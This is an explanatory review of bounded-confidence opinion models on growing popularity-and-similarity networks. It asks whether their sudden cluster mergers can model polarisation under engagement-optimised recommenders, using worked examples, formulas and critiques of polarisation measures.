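# Can bounded-confidence models on popularity-and-similarity networks predict sudden polarisation under engagement-optimised recommender systems?

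## The question and the two opinion models behind it

Opinion dynamics is the study of how views in a population change as people influence one another. Researchers, many of them physicists and mathematicians, write a simple rule for what happens when people meet, apply it thousands of times on a computer, and look at the opinions that remain. In bounded-confidence models, one family of such rules, people respond only to opinions fairly close to their own.

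Early opinion models mostly had people average their opinions, which tends to end in unanimity. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that splits into two camps. Bounded confidence is one such assumption. Under the same rule, tolerant people converge, while intolerant people split into groups that no longer affect each other.

Social media has given these models a new use, because software now strongly influences whom people hear from. The worry about sudden polarisation comes from a simulation in *Bounded confidence dynamics generates opinion cascades on growing scale-free networks* (Hernandez, Deffuant and Gandica, 2025), in which small fringe groups remain stable for a while and then abruptly merge with a large one. Whether such a model could predict sudden polarisation on a platform that picks content and contacts to keep its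 users engaged depends on what the model assumes and on what "polarisation" means.

### Opinions as numbers

Both standard models represent an opinion as a number between 0 and 1. This suits some subjects better than others. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, gives prices, tax rates and economic forecasts as examples, because two people who disagree about a tax rate can always compromise on a rate in between. Researchers often extend this to the left-right political spectrum. Surveys also use numerical scales for political opinions. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, cite a European Social Survey question that asks people to answer on a scale from 0 to 10 whether European unification has gone too far or should go further.

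The confidence bound, written ε, is the largest difference of opinion at which one person still influences another. If ε is 0.2, a person with an opinion of 0.5 responds to anyone whose opinion is between 0.3 and 0.7 and ignores everyone else. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues) offers two interpretations of the bound. People whose views are too far apart may not talk to each other because of a lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. Alternatively, the bound may measure uncertainty, so that people who are less sure of their own view consider a wider range of others. *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (Meng, Van Gorder and Porter, 2017) connects the bound to selective exposure, which is people's tendency to favour information that supports their existing views.

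Distant opinions neither attract nor repel in these models. The pull between two people grows with the distance between their opinions, so it is strongest just inside the bound, then drops to zero just outside it. Gandica and Deffuant (2023), in *Bounded confidence model on growing populations*, note that this jump is hard to justify psychologically, and it matters for small clusters.

### The two update rules

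In the Deffuant model, two people meet at a time. Weisbuch and his co-authors had farmers in mind, who were deciding whether to adopt greener practices under a new European agricultural policy. The computer picks a pair at random, with opinions x and y. If they differ by ε or more, nothing happens. If they differ by less, both move:

new x = x + μ(y − x)
new y = y + μ(x − y)

The number μ, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far they move. At 0.5, the usual choice, both land on the midpoint.

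In the Hegselmann-Krause model everyone moves at once. Each person looks up all the opinions within ε of their own, their own included, and adopts the average:

new x = average of all opinions within ε of x

Meng and colleagues suggest that the first rule fits large populations where people talk in small groups, and the second fits meetings with many participants.

In an example with ε = 0.25 and μ = 0.5, Ann's opinion is 0.10, Ben's is 0.30, Cara's is 0.50 and Dan's is 0.80. Ann and Ben are close enough to influence each other, and so are Ben and Cara. Dan is 0.30 from Cara, whose opinion is closest to his, so nobody influences him.

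| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Deffuant, if Ann and Ben meet first | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Deffuant, if Ben and Cara meet first | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hegselmann-Krause, after one round | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hegselmann-Krause, after two rounds | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

In the first Deffuant case, Ben moves towards Ann and out of Cara's reach. Every remaining gap is at least 0.30, so opinions stop changing after a single conversation, leaving the population in three groups. If Ben meets Cara first, he ends up in a group with her and Ann is left alone. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, Ben hears both neighbours at once and stays where he is, and all three agree by the second round.

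So the same people with the same tolerance can end up in different groups depending on who meets whom and in what order. The effect extends beyond tiny examples. Lorenz reports work showing that, for a large range of ε, someone who controlled the schedule of meetings in the Deffuant model could force or prevent consensus.

A Deffuant meeting moves two people's opinions by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the population's average opinion never changes. The average can change under Hegselmann-Krause. It stays at 0.425 in the table only because Ann, Ben and Cara start out evenly spaced.

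### How many clusters form

The standard experiment starts with opinions spread uniformly from 0 to 1 in a fully mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone. In the Deffuant model, opinions then settle into clusters more than ε apart, and the members of each cluster hold practically the same opinion. Weisbuch and colleagues found that the number of clusters is roughly 1/(2ε) rounded down, so a bound of 0.3 gives one cluster, 0.2 gives two and 0.1 gives five. Roughly, this is because each cluster draws people in from a distance of ε on either side, covering a stretch of 2ε, and about 1/(2ε) such stretches fit on the scale.

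The rule comes from simulation. Nobody has derived it in general because, according to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), the model has no analytical solution. *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, by Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner, gives a more precise spacing of about 2.155ε between large clusters when there are many of them, so the rule slightly overcounts. The rule also implies that one central cluster gives way to two at ε = 0.25, while *When group level is different from the population level* (2010) lists this first split at ε ≈ 0.266. The rule is even less reliable when the population is not fully mixed. On square grids and on networks with a few very popular members, the number of groups also depends on population size.

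The rule also does not carry over to the Hegselmann-Krause model. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people, starting each run from the same random set of opinions and changing only the bound, ε. At ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions survived. At 0.15 there were two camps, whereas the 1/(2ε) rule would give three, and at 0.25 everyone agreed.

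All these counts refer to major clusters. The Deffuant model also produces minor clusters at the edges of the scale and between the major ones, but for years most researchers who worked with it paid them little attention. Lorenz recounts that the early papers left out single-member clusters because they made the rest hard to count. *Persuasion dynamics* tracked only clusters that held a fixed share of the population and treated the others as outliers.

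This was understandable because minor clusters are tiny. Ben-Naim and colleagues calculated that a typical minor cluster is about one ten-thousandth the size of a major one. A major cluster of 10,000 people would therefore come with a minor cluster of one or two people, or perhaps a dozen at the very edge of the scale. A simulation with a thousand people will often show no minor clusters.

Minor clusters are still a real feature of the model. When ε is 0.48, most people are within range of someone near the middle, and the middle contracts towards 0.5. People near 0 and 1 get pulled inwards one by one when they happen to meet someone in range. But the central group keeps narrowing until it has no members within 0.48 of a person at 0.01. Anyone who has not moved far enough inwards by then stays behind permanently. Lorenz finds no such clusters in the Hegselmann-Krause model, where everyone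 hears everyone in range at every round, so nobody is missed by chance.

Gandica and Deffuant find that when new people keep arriving, minor clusters appear every time, hold significant numbers of people, and sit about one confidence bound away from the major ones. This happens because some newcomers' opinions are too far from every major cluster to be influenced by it. In a growing population, minor clusters survive even if influence fades out smoothly near the bound. These results are reasons to take minor clusters more seriously, but in a fixed population this smooth rule almost eliminates them, so their existence there depends on an implausibly sharp cut-off.

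### Who meets whom

Full mixing is a poor description of a social network, and three further ideas are needed to get from these models to a platform.

Preferential attachment means that newcomers to a network tend to link to people who already have many links. In the simplest version, a member's chance of gaining a new link is proportional to the number of links they already have. If three members have six, three and one links, a newcomer who makes one link picks them with probability 60%, 30% and 10%. As more newcomers join, this produces a few hubs with a very large number of links and many members with hardly any, a pattern that network scientists call scale-free. In *The Role of Homophily in the Emergence of Opinion Controversies*, Gargiulo and Gandica (2017) explain preferential attachment by visibility, since someone with many friends moves in many circles and so meets more people.

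Homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, affects which links exist in a network, while the confidence bound determines whether linked people can influence each other's opinions. A person may follow someone whose views are too distant to influence them, and may never come across a stranger whose views would have persuaded them. Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics*, treat the bound as a form of homophily, but it helps to separate the two when describing a network. Gargiulo and Gandica combine popularity and homophily in a single linking rule, under which a newcomer is more likely to link to people who have more links and whose opinions are closer to the newcomer's own.

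A recommender system is software that selects or ranks what a user sees, such as posts in a feed, videos to play next or accounts to follow. An engagement-optimised recommender ranks by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply or stay, though what companies optimise is more complicated. Neither basic model includes a recommender. In a model, ranking posts would change which pairs meet, and suggesting accounts would change which links form. Gargiulo and Gandica remark that friend recommendations are based partly on popularity and that filtering algorithms favour contact between similar opinions. They use this to motivate their model but do not test it, so it remains an assumption that their linking rule represents a working recommender.

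### Four things that "polarisation" can mean

Hegselmann and Krause call a population polarised when it ends in two camps. Other researchers define the word differently, and four of the meanings matter here.

Spread is how far opinions lie from their average, usually measured by the variance (the mean squared distance). The number of clusters is a count of opinion groups. Bimodality is the degree to which opinions concentrate around two values with few in between. A common statistic for it is Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which for large samples is (skewness² + 1) divided by kurtosis and has a maximum of 1. Skewness measures lopsidedness, and kurtosis measures the weight of the tails. Hostility between groups, which political scientists call affective polarisation, is dislike of the other side, whatever its opinions are.

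The first three can be worked out for some simple populations.

| Population | Variance | Clusters | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | no separate clusters | 0.56 |
| Half at 0.25, half at 0.75 | 0.0625 | 2 | 1 |
| 85% at 0.25, 15% at 0.75 | 0.032 | 2 | 1 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

Most people would call the population in the second row more divided than the one in the first, yet its variance is lower. Squeezing each half of the scale to its own midpoint turns the first population into the second, and this reduces the variance. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) makes the general objection that a population can become more clustered yet count as less polarised when polarisation is measured by variance. Starnini and colleagues suggest the uniform distribution as a sensible dividing line between consensus and polarisation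 when measuring by spread, which would put two equal camps at 0.25 and 0.75 on the consensus side.

In the Deffuant model, each successful meeting brings two people's opinions closer together without changing the population's average, so it always lowers the variance. The spread of opinions in a fixed population can therefore never increase, however many camps form. If polarisation is measured by spread, the model cannot generate it without outside influence, such as newcomers with new opinions.

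The other measures also have problems. *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (2022) objects to counting clusters because, in a case like the third row, where 85% of people share one opinion, the population is close to consensus however many small groups make up the rest. The bimodality coefficient also fails to detect this, since it equals 1 for any population concentrated at exactly two points, regardless of how far apart they are or how unequal the groups are. Hostility cannot be calculated from opinions alone. Two towns could have identical opinions on tax but differ in how cordial neighbours are to each other, and a bounded-confidence model has no variable for that difference.

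These conflicts between measures also arise outside toy examples. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) ran an opinion model on the Facebook networks of 100 colleges and found that bimodality rose even though the process drives variance to zero. In survey data from around the world, *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) found that countries with a wider spread of views on social liberalism tended to score lower on bimodality, with a correlation of −0.31 or −0.49 depending on the method. On four other subjects the correlation ranged from −0.25 to +0.44. Some of this is an artefact, because the bimodality score depends strongly on how many questions the survey asked, and the study declines to rank countries by it. Even so, these results give little reason to think that one measure can substitute for another.

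Segregation is a separate property, the degree to which links join people with similar opinions. A network can be highly segregated even when its groups' opinions are close together on the scale.

### Three claims to test

The question of whether bounded-confidence models can predict sudden polarisation combines three claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The first claim is that minor clusters persist. This is almost trivially true in a fixed population where everyone has the same bound, ε. Once clusters are more than ε apart, their members can't change each other's opinions, and Hegselmann and Krause show that in their model a split is permanent. The claim becomes interesting when people keep arriving and links keep forming, because these changes could end a cluster's isolation. On a platform, the evidence would be a small group that keeps a stable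 opinion for a long time alongside a much larger group.

The second claim is that minor clusters merge abruptly with major ones. This cannot happen in the basic models with fixed populations, so any merger must come from something added to the model. In an early example, Weisbuch and colleagues mixed levels of tolerance, simulating 192 people with a bound of 0.2 and eight with a bound of 0.4. Two large clusters formed near 0.35 and 0.75 and appeared stable. The eight more tolerant people moved between them, drawing each cluster slightly inwards. Once the gap fell below 0.2, the less tolerant majority could suddenly influence one another across it, and the two clusters collapsed into one. Both clusters were large, so this was not a minor cluster joining a major one, but it shows how a sharp threshold can turn slow drift into a sudden merger. Newcomers with links to both sides are another possible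 addition.

The third claim, by far the most demanding, is that real platforms behave this way, and predictably enough to forecast. A forecaster would need users' opinions on a common scale, their links, how the platform chooses contacts, and a value for the confidence bound ε. Meng and colleagues describe measuring that bound in a population as an open question for many applications. Chance also limits forecasting. Which groups Ann, Ben and Cara ended up in depended on a single early conversation, so even a perfect model could often give only probabilities. To be useful, a forecaster would have to say in advance which cluster is likely to merge and within what period, and be right more often than someone who knew only how frequently such mergers occur.

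## Simulations of growing networks: how small clusters form and suddenly merge

In a fixed population, minor clusters are tiny and stay separate permanently once they are out of everyone else's range. Both of these things change when people keep arriving and each newcomer links to only a few others. Three studies, all co-written by Yerali Gandica, added these features step by step. Gargiulo and Gandica placed people on a network but let nobody join after opinions started to change. Gandica and Deffuant let people join but used no network, so anyone could meet anyone. Hernandez and colleagues combined a growing population with a network and found that clusters merged abruptly, in events they call opinion cascades.

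### Linking by popularity and similarity

Gargiulo and Gandica built their networks one person at a time, using the degree-plus-homophily rule ("degree" is the technical term for a person's number of links). For each newcomer, the computer gives every existing member a weight:

weight = number of links × exp(−β × opinion distance)

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. A member's chance of receiving a link is their weight divided by the total weight of all members. The homophily strength, β, sets how steeply this chance falls with distance. At β = 0 opinions make no difference and the rule reduces to preferential attachment, while at very high β only similarity matters.

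Suppose a newcomer has to choose between a hub with 30 links whose opinion is 0.3 away and an ordinary member with three links whose opinion is 0.1 away. The newcomer picks the hub 91% of the time at β = 0, 33% at β = 15 and 2% at β = 30. At β = 15, having ten times as many links makes up for about 0.15 of extra opinion distance.

The networks had 1,000 people, each of whom made three links on arrival. Hubs still formed when β was above zero, but homophily limited their size. The networks also divided into communities, groups with many internal links and few links to each other. As β rose, the communities became more distinct and the opinions inside each one became more alike, though some links still ran between communities.

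Gargiulo and Gandica then froze the network and ran the Deffuant model on it, so that only people with a link could meet. They reasoned that friendships form slowly and reflect a person's general outlook, while opinions about a referendum or a news story form too quickly for friendships to adjust.

Fortunato had found earlier, in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*, that complete consensus requires a bound above 0.5 whatever the network looks like. That is higher than the bound of about 0.27 at which a fully mixed population settles into one major cluster, because complete consensus requires everyone to join that cluster. Gargiulo and Gandica ran 100 simulations for each setting and found the same threshold of 0.5 when β was zero. They also found that populations reached consensus at lower and lower bounds as β rose, and concluded that with extremely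 strong homophily any bound would be enough.

Many people expect the opposite, since homophily is a standard explanation for why societies divide. It happens because homophily keeps people near the ends of the scale linked to others whose opinions are close enough to influence them. Without homophily, moderates quickly converge on the middle. Someone with an extreme opinion is linked to people of all opinions, but most of them soon move to the middle and out of range, leaving that person with nobody to respond to. With strong homophily, that person's contacts have similar opinions, and some of those contacts know people who are slightly more moderate. Each community quickly reaches agreement internally, and neighbouring communities then gradually shift each other's opinions through the links between them. People can therefore move from the edge to the centre in small steps without ever responding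 to anyone whose opinion is far from their own.

So homophily made agreement slower but more complete, at least when people influenced only each other (adding a dominant media outlet to the model changes the outcome). The β values in this study are not directly comparable with later ones because opinions ran from −1 to 1. Distances are twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1, so β = 20 here has the same effect as β = 40 on that scale.

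### Newcomers keep minor clusters alive

Network growth alone does not necessarily change how opinions end up by much. In *Bounded confidence model on a still growing scale-free network*, Sousa let a network grow by preferential attachment, without homophily, while opinions were changing, and got much the same results as on a finished network. But Sousa ran a million rounds of updating between arrivals, so each newcomer joined a population that had already settled. Sousa also counted the opinions that remained at the end, which would miss a small group that formed and later merged.

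In Gandica and Deffuant's simulations, people arrived much faster and there was no network. One version started with 1,000 people and added about ten per round, where each round had as many meetings as there were people. After 200 rounds the population was about 3,000. Another version started with five people and added about five per round for 500 rounds. Newcomers' opinions were equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.

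To separate major from minor clusters, they scored each cluster by multiplying its share of the population by the effective number of clusters, a count that gives very small clusters almost no weight. A typical major cluster scores about 1. They called clusters scoring above 0.6 primary and those scoring below 0.2 secondary, which correspond to major and minor clusters here. In one example, the scores from left to right along the opinion scale were 0.02, 1.02, 0.04, 1.05 and 0.01, meaning two major clusters with a minor cluster between them and another at each end. These minor clusters were between 1% and 4% of the size of a major one, compared with the 0.01% that Ben-Naim and colleagues calculated for fixed populations.

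The extra members are newcomers whose opinions are more than ε from every major cluster. If ε is 0.3 and the only major cluster is at 0.5, these are the 40% who arrive with opinions below 0.2 or above 0.8. They can influence only each other and a few people in between, so they form their own groups.

Gandica and Deffuant asked whether this process differs from the one that leaves stragglers in a fixed population. They suspected that stragglers result from the sudden cut-off in influence at the confidence bound. The strong pull just inside the bound would quickly empty the edge of a major cluster's range, leaving nobody there to draw in the people just outside.

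They therefore tested a smooth rule, under which influence fades to zero as the distance approaches the bound:

new x = x + μ(y − x)(ε − |y − x|)

With ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, two people whose opinions are 0.19 apart would each move 0.095 under the standard rule but less than 0.001 under the smooth one. Under the smooth rule, people near the edge of a cluster's range drift inwards slowly and can influence others further out as they move. If minor clusters depended entirely on the cut-off, the smooth rule should remove them.

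The smooth rule nearly eliminated minor clusters in fixed populations, but only made them less common in growing ones. With ε at about 0.13, growing populations still averaged 0.65 minor clusters per simulation. Gandica and Deffuant concluded that the arrival of people in areas free of influence is itself a cause of minor clusters in a growing population. The test has a flaw, because the smooth rule also weakens influence at every distance. At ε = 0.2, the largest possible move is 0.005, compared with almost 0.1 under the standard rule. Some of the remaining minor clusters may therefore form because people move more slowly relative to the rate of arrivals. The main conclusion still seems right, since newcomers in areas that no major cluster can reach have nobody to pull them out, however fast people move.

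In a fully mixed population, minor clusters last even though newcomers also keep arriving between clusters, within range of both. Gandica and Deffuant attribute this to the large difference in size between the clusters, so that most of these newcomers join the major cluster without meeting anyone from the minor one. For example, with ε = 0.3, a newcomer at 0.65 is in range of both a major cluster at 0.5 and a minor one at 0.83. If the newcomer's first three meetings are all with members of the major cluster, the newcomer moves to about 0.52 and can no longer influence the minor cluster. The chance of this is about 89% when the major cluster is 25 times as large as the minor one, but only 12.5% when the two are equally large. Newcomers between equally large clusters therefore go back and forth, drawing both inwards until they merge.

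### Growth and homophily together

Hernandez and colleagues used the degree-plus-homophily rule in a population that grows while opinions change. Their simulation repeats four steps:

1. The computer picks two people who have a link and applies the Deffuant rule to them, with μ = 0.5.
2. With a small probability, a newcomer joins with a random opinion between 0 and 1.
3. The newcomer makes a fixed number of links under the degree-plus-homophily rule.
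4. The clock advances by 1/N, where N is the current population.

One unit of time therefore contains as many meetings as there are people. In the simulations presented as typical, ε was 0.3, each newcomer made three links, and about three people joined per unit of time. The population started with ten people, all linked to each other.

Minor clusters kept forming near the ends of the scale, slightly more than ε from a major cluster. When β was between 15 and 20, they stayed fairly stable for a time and then suddenly merged with the major cluster. Above 20 they still merged, but more slowly and smoothly. In the fully mixed population, by contrast, minor clusters lasted. The mergers also fit Gargiulo and Gandica's finding that stronger homophily on frozen networks slowed agreement without preventing it. A merger leaves fewer clusters, so whether it counts as polarisation is a separate question.

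When Hernandez and colleagues looked for communities in the network at the end of a simulation, they found one for each minor cluster, including those that had already merged. Members of the merged clusters had adopted the majority opinion but still had most of their links with each other.

### How a few newcomers move a whole cluster

Hernandez and colleagues attribute the mergers to bridge agents, newcomers who have links to both a minor and a major cluster. To test this, they started with 225 people at opinion 0.5 and 25 at 0.83, with no links between the two clusters. The gap of 0.33 is just over the confidence bound of 0.3. They then added one person per unit of time for 150 units, and ran the simulation 10,000 times each for β = 15 and β = 30.

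For example, a newcomer might arrive at 0.65 with two links to the major cluster and one to the minor cluster. The newcomer first meets their contact in the minor cluster, who is at 0.83, and both move to 0.74. The newcomer then meets someone from the major cluster, and both move to 0.62. The contact has moved closer to the major cluster without ever meeting anyone from it. When the contact next talks to an old friend at 0.83, the friend moves to 0.785, so the shift towards the major cluster spreads through the minor one.

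In a fully mixed population, the person at 0.74 could meet anyone in the major cluster and would probably join it alone. On the network, nearly all of this person's links still lead to the minor cluster. This probably helps explain why the minor cluster moves as a group instead of losing members one at a time.

#### The chance of becoming a bridge agent

How often bridge agents arrive follows from the linking rule. Let p be the chance that a given link from a newcomer goes to the minor cluster. The total weight of a cluster is the number of links its members have, added together, times exp(−β × distance). Every arrival adds three links, and each link has two ends, so a cluster has about six link ends per member. The six appears in the weight of both clusters and cancels, leaving only the cluster sizes. For a newcomer whose opinion x is between 0.5 and 0.83:

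p = 25 exp(−β(0.83 − x)) / [225 exp(−β(x − 0.5)) + 25 exp(−β(0.83 − x))]

which simplifies to:

p = 1 / [1 + 9 exp(β(1.33 − 2x))]

All three links go to the minor cluster with probability p³ and to the major cluster with probability (1 − p)³. Otherwise the newcomer is a bridge agent:

P(bridge) = 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

This ignores that a newcomer cannot link to the same person twice. Hernandez and colleagues include that correction, which is small for clusters of this size.

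For a newcomer at 0.78, close to the minor cluster, p is 0.78 at β = 15 and 0.99 at β = 30. The newcomer therefore has a 52% chance of becoming a bridge agent at β = 15 but less than a 3% chance at β = 30, because it then almost always links only to the minor cluster.

Individual popularity also drops out of the formula, a consequence that Hernandez and colleagues do not discuss. If newcomers ignored link counts and chose by similarity alone, p would be the same, because the larger cluster would still contain more people to choose from. On this account, cascades need growth, homophily and few links per newcomer, but not hubs. Hubs might still affect how quickly opinions spread inside a cluster. A simulation without the popularity term would settle whether hubs matter, but the study does not include one.

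#### Bridges compared with recruits

Hernandez and colleagues plot these probabilities for newcomers with different opinions but do not total them over all arrivals. The totals help to explain why some mergers are fast and others slow. A bridge agent can influence both clusters immediately only if their opinion is within ε of both, which in this set-up means between 0.53 and 0.80. Because the slope of p is 2βp(1 − p), the share of arrivals who are bridge agents in range of both clusters has a simple form:

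share = (3 / 2β) × [p at 0.80 − p at 0.53]

At β = 15 this is 0.1 × (0.864 − 0.002), or 8.6%. At β = 0, where p is 0.1 everywhere, the share is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%. The share who link only to the minor cluster is the average of p³ over the whole scale. The table gives both shares for the starting position and for a later stage, when the minor cluster has drifted to 0.75 and the cluster sizes are unchanged.

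| β | Bridges in range of both, minor cluster at 0.83 | Minor cluster only, at 0.83 | Bridges in range of both, minor cluster at 0.75 | Minor cluster only, at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 9.3% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| 15 | 8.6% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 16.0% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 23.7% | 7.9% | 24.6% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 27.3% | 5.0% | 31.0% |

At β = 0, 27% of newcomers link to both clusters, but most of them are out of range of at least one. Hardly any newcomers link only to the minor cluster, so it gains almost no members of its own. As β increases, newcomers near the minor cluster become more likely to link to it. The share of bridge agents in range of both clusters rises to a peak of about 9% near β = 11. This share falls at higher β because only newcomers in a narrow band of opinions find the two clusters about equally attractive.

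Merger speed depends on both the number of bridge agents and the number of recruits who link only to the minor cluster. These recruits hold the cluster in place by giving its members more contacts who share their opinion. The number of bridge agents changes by less than half between β = 15 and β = 30, which alone is too little to explain the difference between fast and slow mergers. The minor cluster gains about 2.2 of these recruits for each bridge agent in range of both clusters at β = 15, and about 5.5 at β = 30.

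This difference grows once the clusters start to move. When the minor cluster reaches 0.75, the number of recruits per bridge agent falls to 1.5 at β = 15 but rises to about 6 at β = 30. Moving closer therefore strengthens the minor cluster's hold on its members at β = 30 but weakens it at β = 15, which makes the cluster move faster still. The ratio barely changes at β = 20, from 3.3 to 3.1, and Hernandez and colleagues saw mergers change from sudden to gradual near this value of β. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation keeps cluster sizes fixed and gives everyone in a cluster the same opinion.

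The simulations support the general picture. The formula predicted the types of newcomer very accurately at the start and quite well at time 50, but less well at time 100, when opinions within each cluster had spread out. At that point, with β = 15, newcomers with opinions above 0.6 had about a 55% chance of becoming bridge agents and almost no chance of linking only to the minor cluster. With β = 30, nearly all newcomers with opinions above 0.75 still linked only to the minor cluster.

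At β = 15, the average opinion in the minor cluster moved quickly towards the major cluster between times 40 and 100. Only 40 people had joined by time 40, and by the calculation above, three or four of them would have been bridge agents in range of both clusters. That is very few people to start moving a cluster of 25, and with so few, the timing of any single merger must depend heavily on chance.

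### How far the result extends

Cascades happen only if newcomers make few links. If they make three, a newcomer with contacts in both clusters has at least a third of their initial contacts in the minor one. If they made 30, each with a 10% chance of going to the minor cluster, a typical newcomer would have 27 contacts in the major cluster and three in the minor one, and would nearly always talk to the majority. Hernandez and colleagues use this to explain why minor clusters survive in a fully mixed population, which is like a network where everyone is linked to everyone. They do not report how many links would prevent cascades, which is an important gap because social media users often follow hundreds of accounts.

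The study used only the Deffuant rule, so it cannot show whether cascades would occur if people responded to all their contacts at once. *Opinion Dynamics with Continuous Age Structure* (Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram, 2025) provides the closest evidence, using a rule of the Hegselmann-Krause type. Its simulated population had no network and stayed the same size, but a newcomer with a random opinion replaced each person who reached a maximum age. When the confidence bound was small, many clusters formed close together, and newcomers helped neighbouring clusters merge by acting as bridges between them. In a version of the model for very large populations, a strong central cluster formed, with a smaller cluster near each end of the opinion scale. The small clusters lasted at some settings, but at others they merged with the central cluster, new ones formed in their place, and the cycle repeated.

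This is good evidence that newcomers can cause mergers under other rules and without a network. But Nugent and colleagues found the repeating cycle only in a fairly narrow range of settings, between those that produced two clusters and those where the small outer clusters never merged. A forecaster would need to know a population's confidence bound quite precisely to tell whether its small outer clusters would merge or persist.

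The assumption that newcomers' opinions are spread evenly over the scale is just as important, because it guarantees a steady supply of people with extreme opinions. Markou (2025), in *Opinion dynamics for an increasing population of agents*, studies an opposite case, where every newcomer has the same opinion, again with a rule of the Hegselmann-Krause type. The paper proves that if such a population grows without limit, it eventually converges on the newcomers' opinion, whatever people thought at the start. Real newcomers' opinions would fall somewhere between these extremes. If most people who join a platform already hold mainstream views, minor clusters would gain fewer recruits than they do in the simulations.

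Hernandez and colleagues also judge whether a merger is sudden from the shape of the curves in their plots. They do not define how quickly a merger must happen to count as sudden, or report how long clusters lasted beforehand and what share of them merged abruptly. The averages over 10,000 simulations do not show how abrupt individual mergers were. If each simulation had a very sharp merger but at a different time, the average would still slope gradually, so the minor cluster's movement over 60 units of time at β = 15 could include much faster changes in individual simulations. The controlled test also covered only two values of β, so only the illustrative simulations support the boundary at 20.

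The description of the model is also inconsistent. The text gives the chance that someone joins after each meeting as δ/N, where δ is the intended number of arrivals per unit of time, but the pseudo-code (a step-by-step outline of the program) gives it as 1/N. The two agree in the 10,000-run test, where δ was 1. In the typical simulations δ was 3, so a program that followed the pseudo-code would add people at a third of the stated rate. The rate matters because the model depends on newcomers arriving before opinions have settled. Someone trying to reproduce those simulations would need to check which version the researchers ran.

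Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a minority group could avoid absorption if its members had a much smaller confidence bound than everyone else, which they interpret as radicalisation. They did not simulate this, and everyone in their model has the same bound. Their model also doesn't let anyone leave the population or drop a link, although models with rewiring allow for that.

None of the three studies used data from a platform. The researchers chose the confidence bound, homophily strength, number of links and arrival rate rather than estimating them from real users. Time in the model is a count of meetings. Unless we know how many real conversations, posts or views correspond to one meeting, we cannot tell whether a merger that takes 60 units of time would take an afternoon or several years.

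## Whether a sudden merger is polarisation at all

In an opinion cascade, a fringe group adopts the mainstream opinion, which most people would call the end of a division. This is the main theoretical objection to treating Hernandez and colleagues' result as a model of sudden polarisation. The objection is strong because it follows from how the Deffuant model updates opinions when two agents meet, whatever the network, homophily strength or confidence bound.

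### Why meetings can only reduce the spread

Suppose two people's opinions are a distance d apart and each person moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other. Their moves cancel out, so the population's average opinion stays the same.

For the spread, let c be the population's average and m the midpoint between the two people. They start at m − d/2 and m + d/2, so their squared deviations from the average add up to:

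(m − d/2 − c)² + (m + d/2 − c)² = 2(m − c)² + d²/2

The meeting changes neither m nor c, but it shrinks the gap from d to (1 − 2μ)d. The sum of squared deviations therefore falls by:

d²/2 − (1 − 2μ)²d²/2 = 2μ(1 − μ)d²

This is positive for any μ between 0 and 1. At the usual value of 0.5 it equals d²/2, so two people at 0.5 and 0.7 who meet in the middle lower the sum by 0.02. The proof holds however the two people came to meet, so a recommender that picked every pair could change how fast a fixed population loses spread, but it could not reverse the loss.

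In the controlled test by Hernandez and colleagues, the average opinion at the start is (225 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.83) / 250 = 0.533. If the clusters merged completely and newcomers added no opinions of their own, everyone would end up there. The majority would move 0.033 towards the fringe, and the fringe would move 0.297 towards the majority. The variance would fall from 0.0098 to zero, and the two clusters would become one, so the distribution could not be bimodal. Extremeness, which Starnini and colleagues treat separately from polarisation, would stay the same if 0.5 is the neutral opinion, because people's average distance from neutral would be 0.033 both before and after the merger.

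Only newcomers can increase the spread of opinions in this model. In a population of N people with average opinion c, a newcomer with opinion x adds (x − c)² × N/(N + 1) to the sum of squared deviations. The variance rises if the newcomer is more than about one standard deviation from the average. The standard deviation at the start of the controlled test is 0.099, so about 80% of newcomers raise the variance when they arrive. The 150 newcomers expected over the test add roughly 12.6 to the sum, compared with 2.45 from the original gap between the clusters.

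The variance over a whole simulation could therefore rise or fall, depending on how quickly the population absorbs newcomers. But newcomers add spread one person at a time, while the sudden merger removes it. If a growing fringe counts as polarisation, the model predicts that polarisation builds gradually and ends abruptly, whereas the usual worry is that it appears suddenly.

There is an exception when the population has two major clusters. Starnini and colleagues note that some researchers reserve the word "polarised" for a population with exactly two camps, so that going from three groups to two makes it more polarised. They also describe an index by the economists Esteban and Ray that gives extra weight to large groups. In one version, with each group's share of the population written as p, it is:

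index = 4 × the sum, over all ordered pairs of groups, of p₁² × p₂ × the distance between them

Two equal camps at 0 and 1 score the maximum of 1 on the index. Now suppose that 45% of people are at 0.25, 45% are at 0.75 and 10% are at 0.5. If the middle group merges with the upper camp, the combined camp settles at about 0.705. The variance falls from 0.056 to 0.051, but the index rises from 0.41 to 0.45. The index also rises from 0.46 to 0.54 if the 10% start on the fringe at 0.02 instead and merge with the lower camp.

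So an abrupt merger can sharpen a division between two large camps, if polarisation means something other than spread. This does not apply to the controlled test, which had only one major cluster.

### Late mergers in the Hegselmann-Krause model

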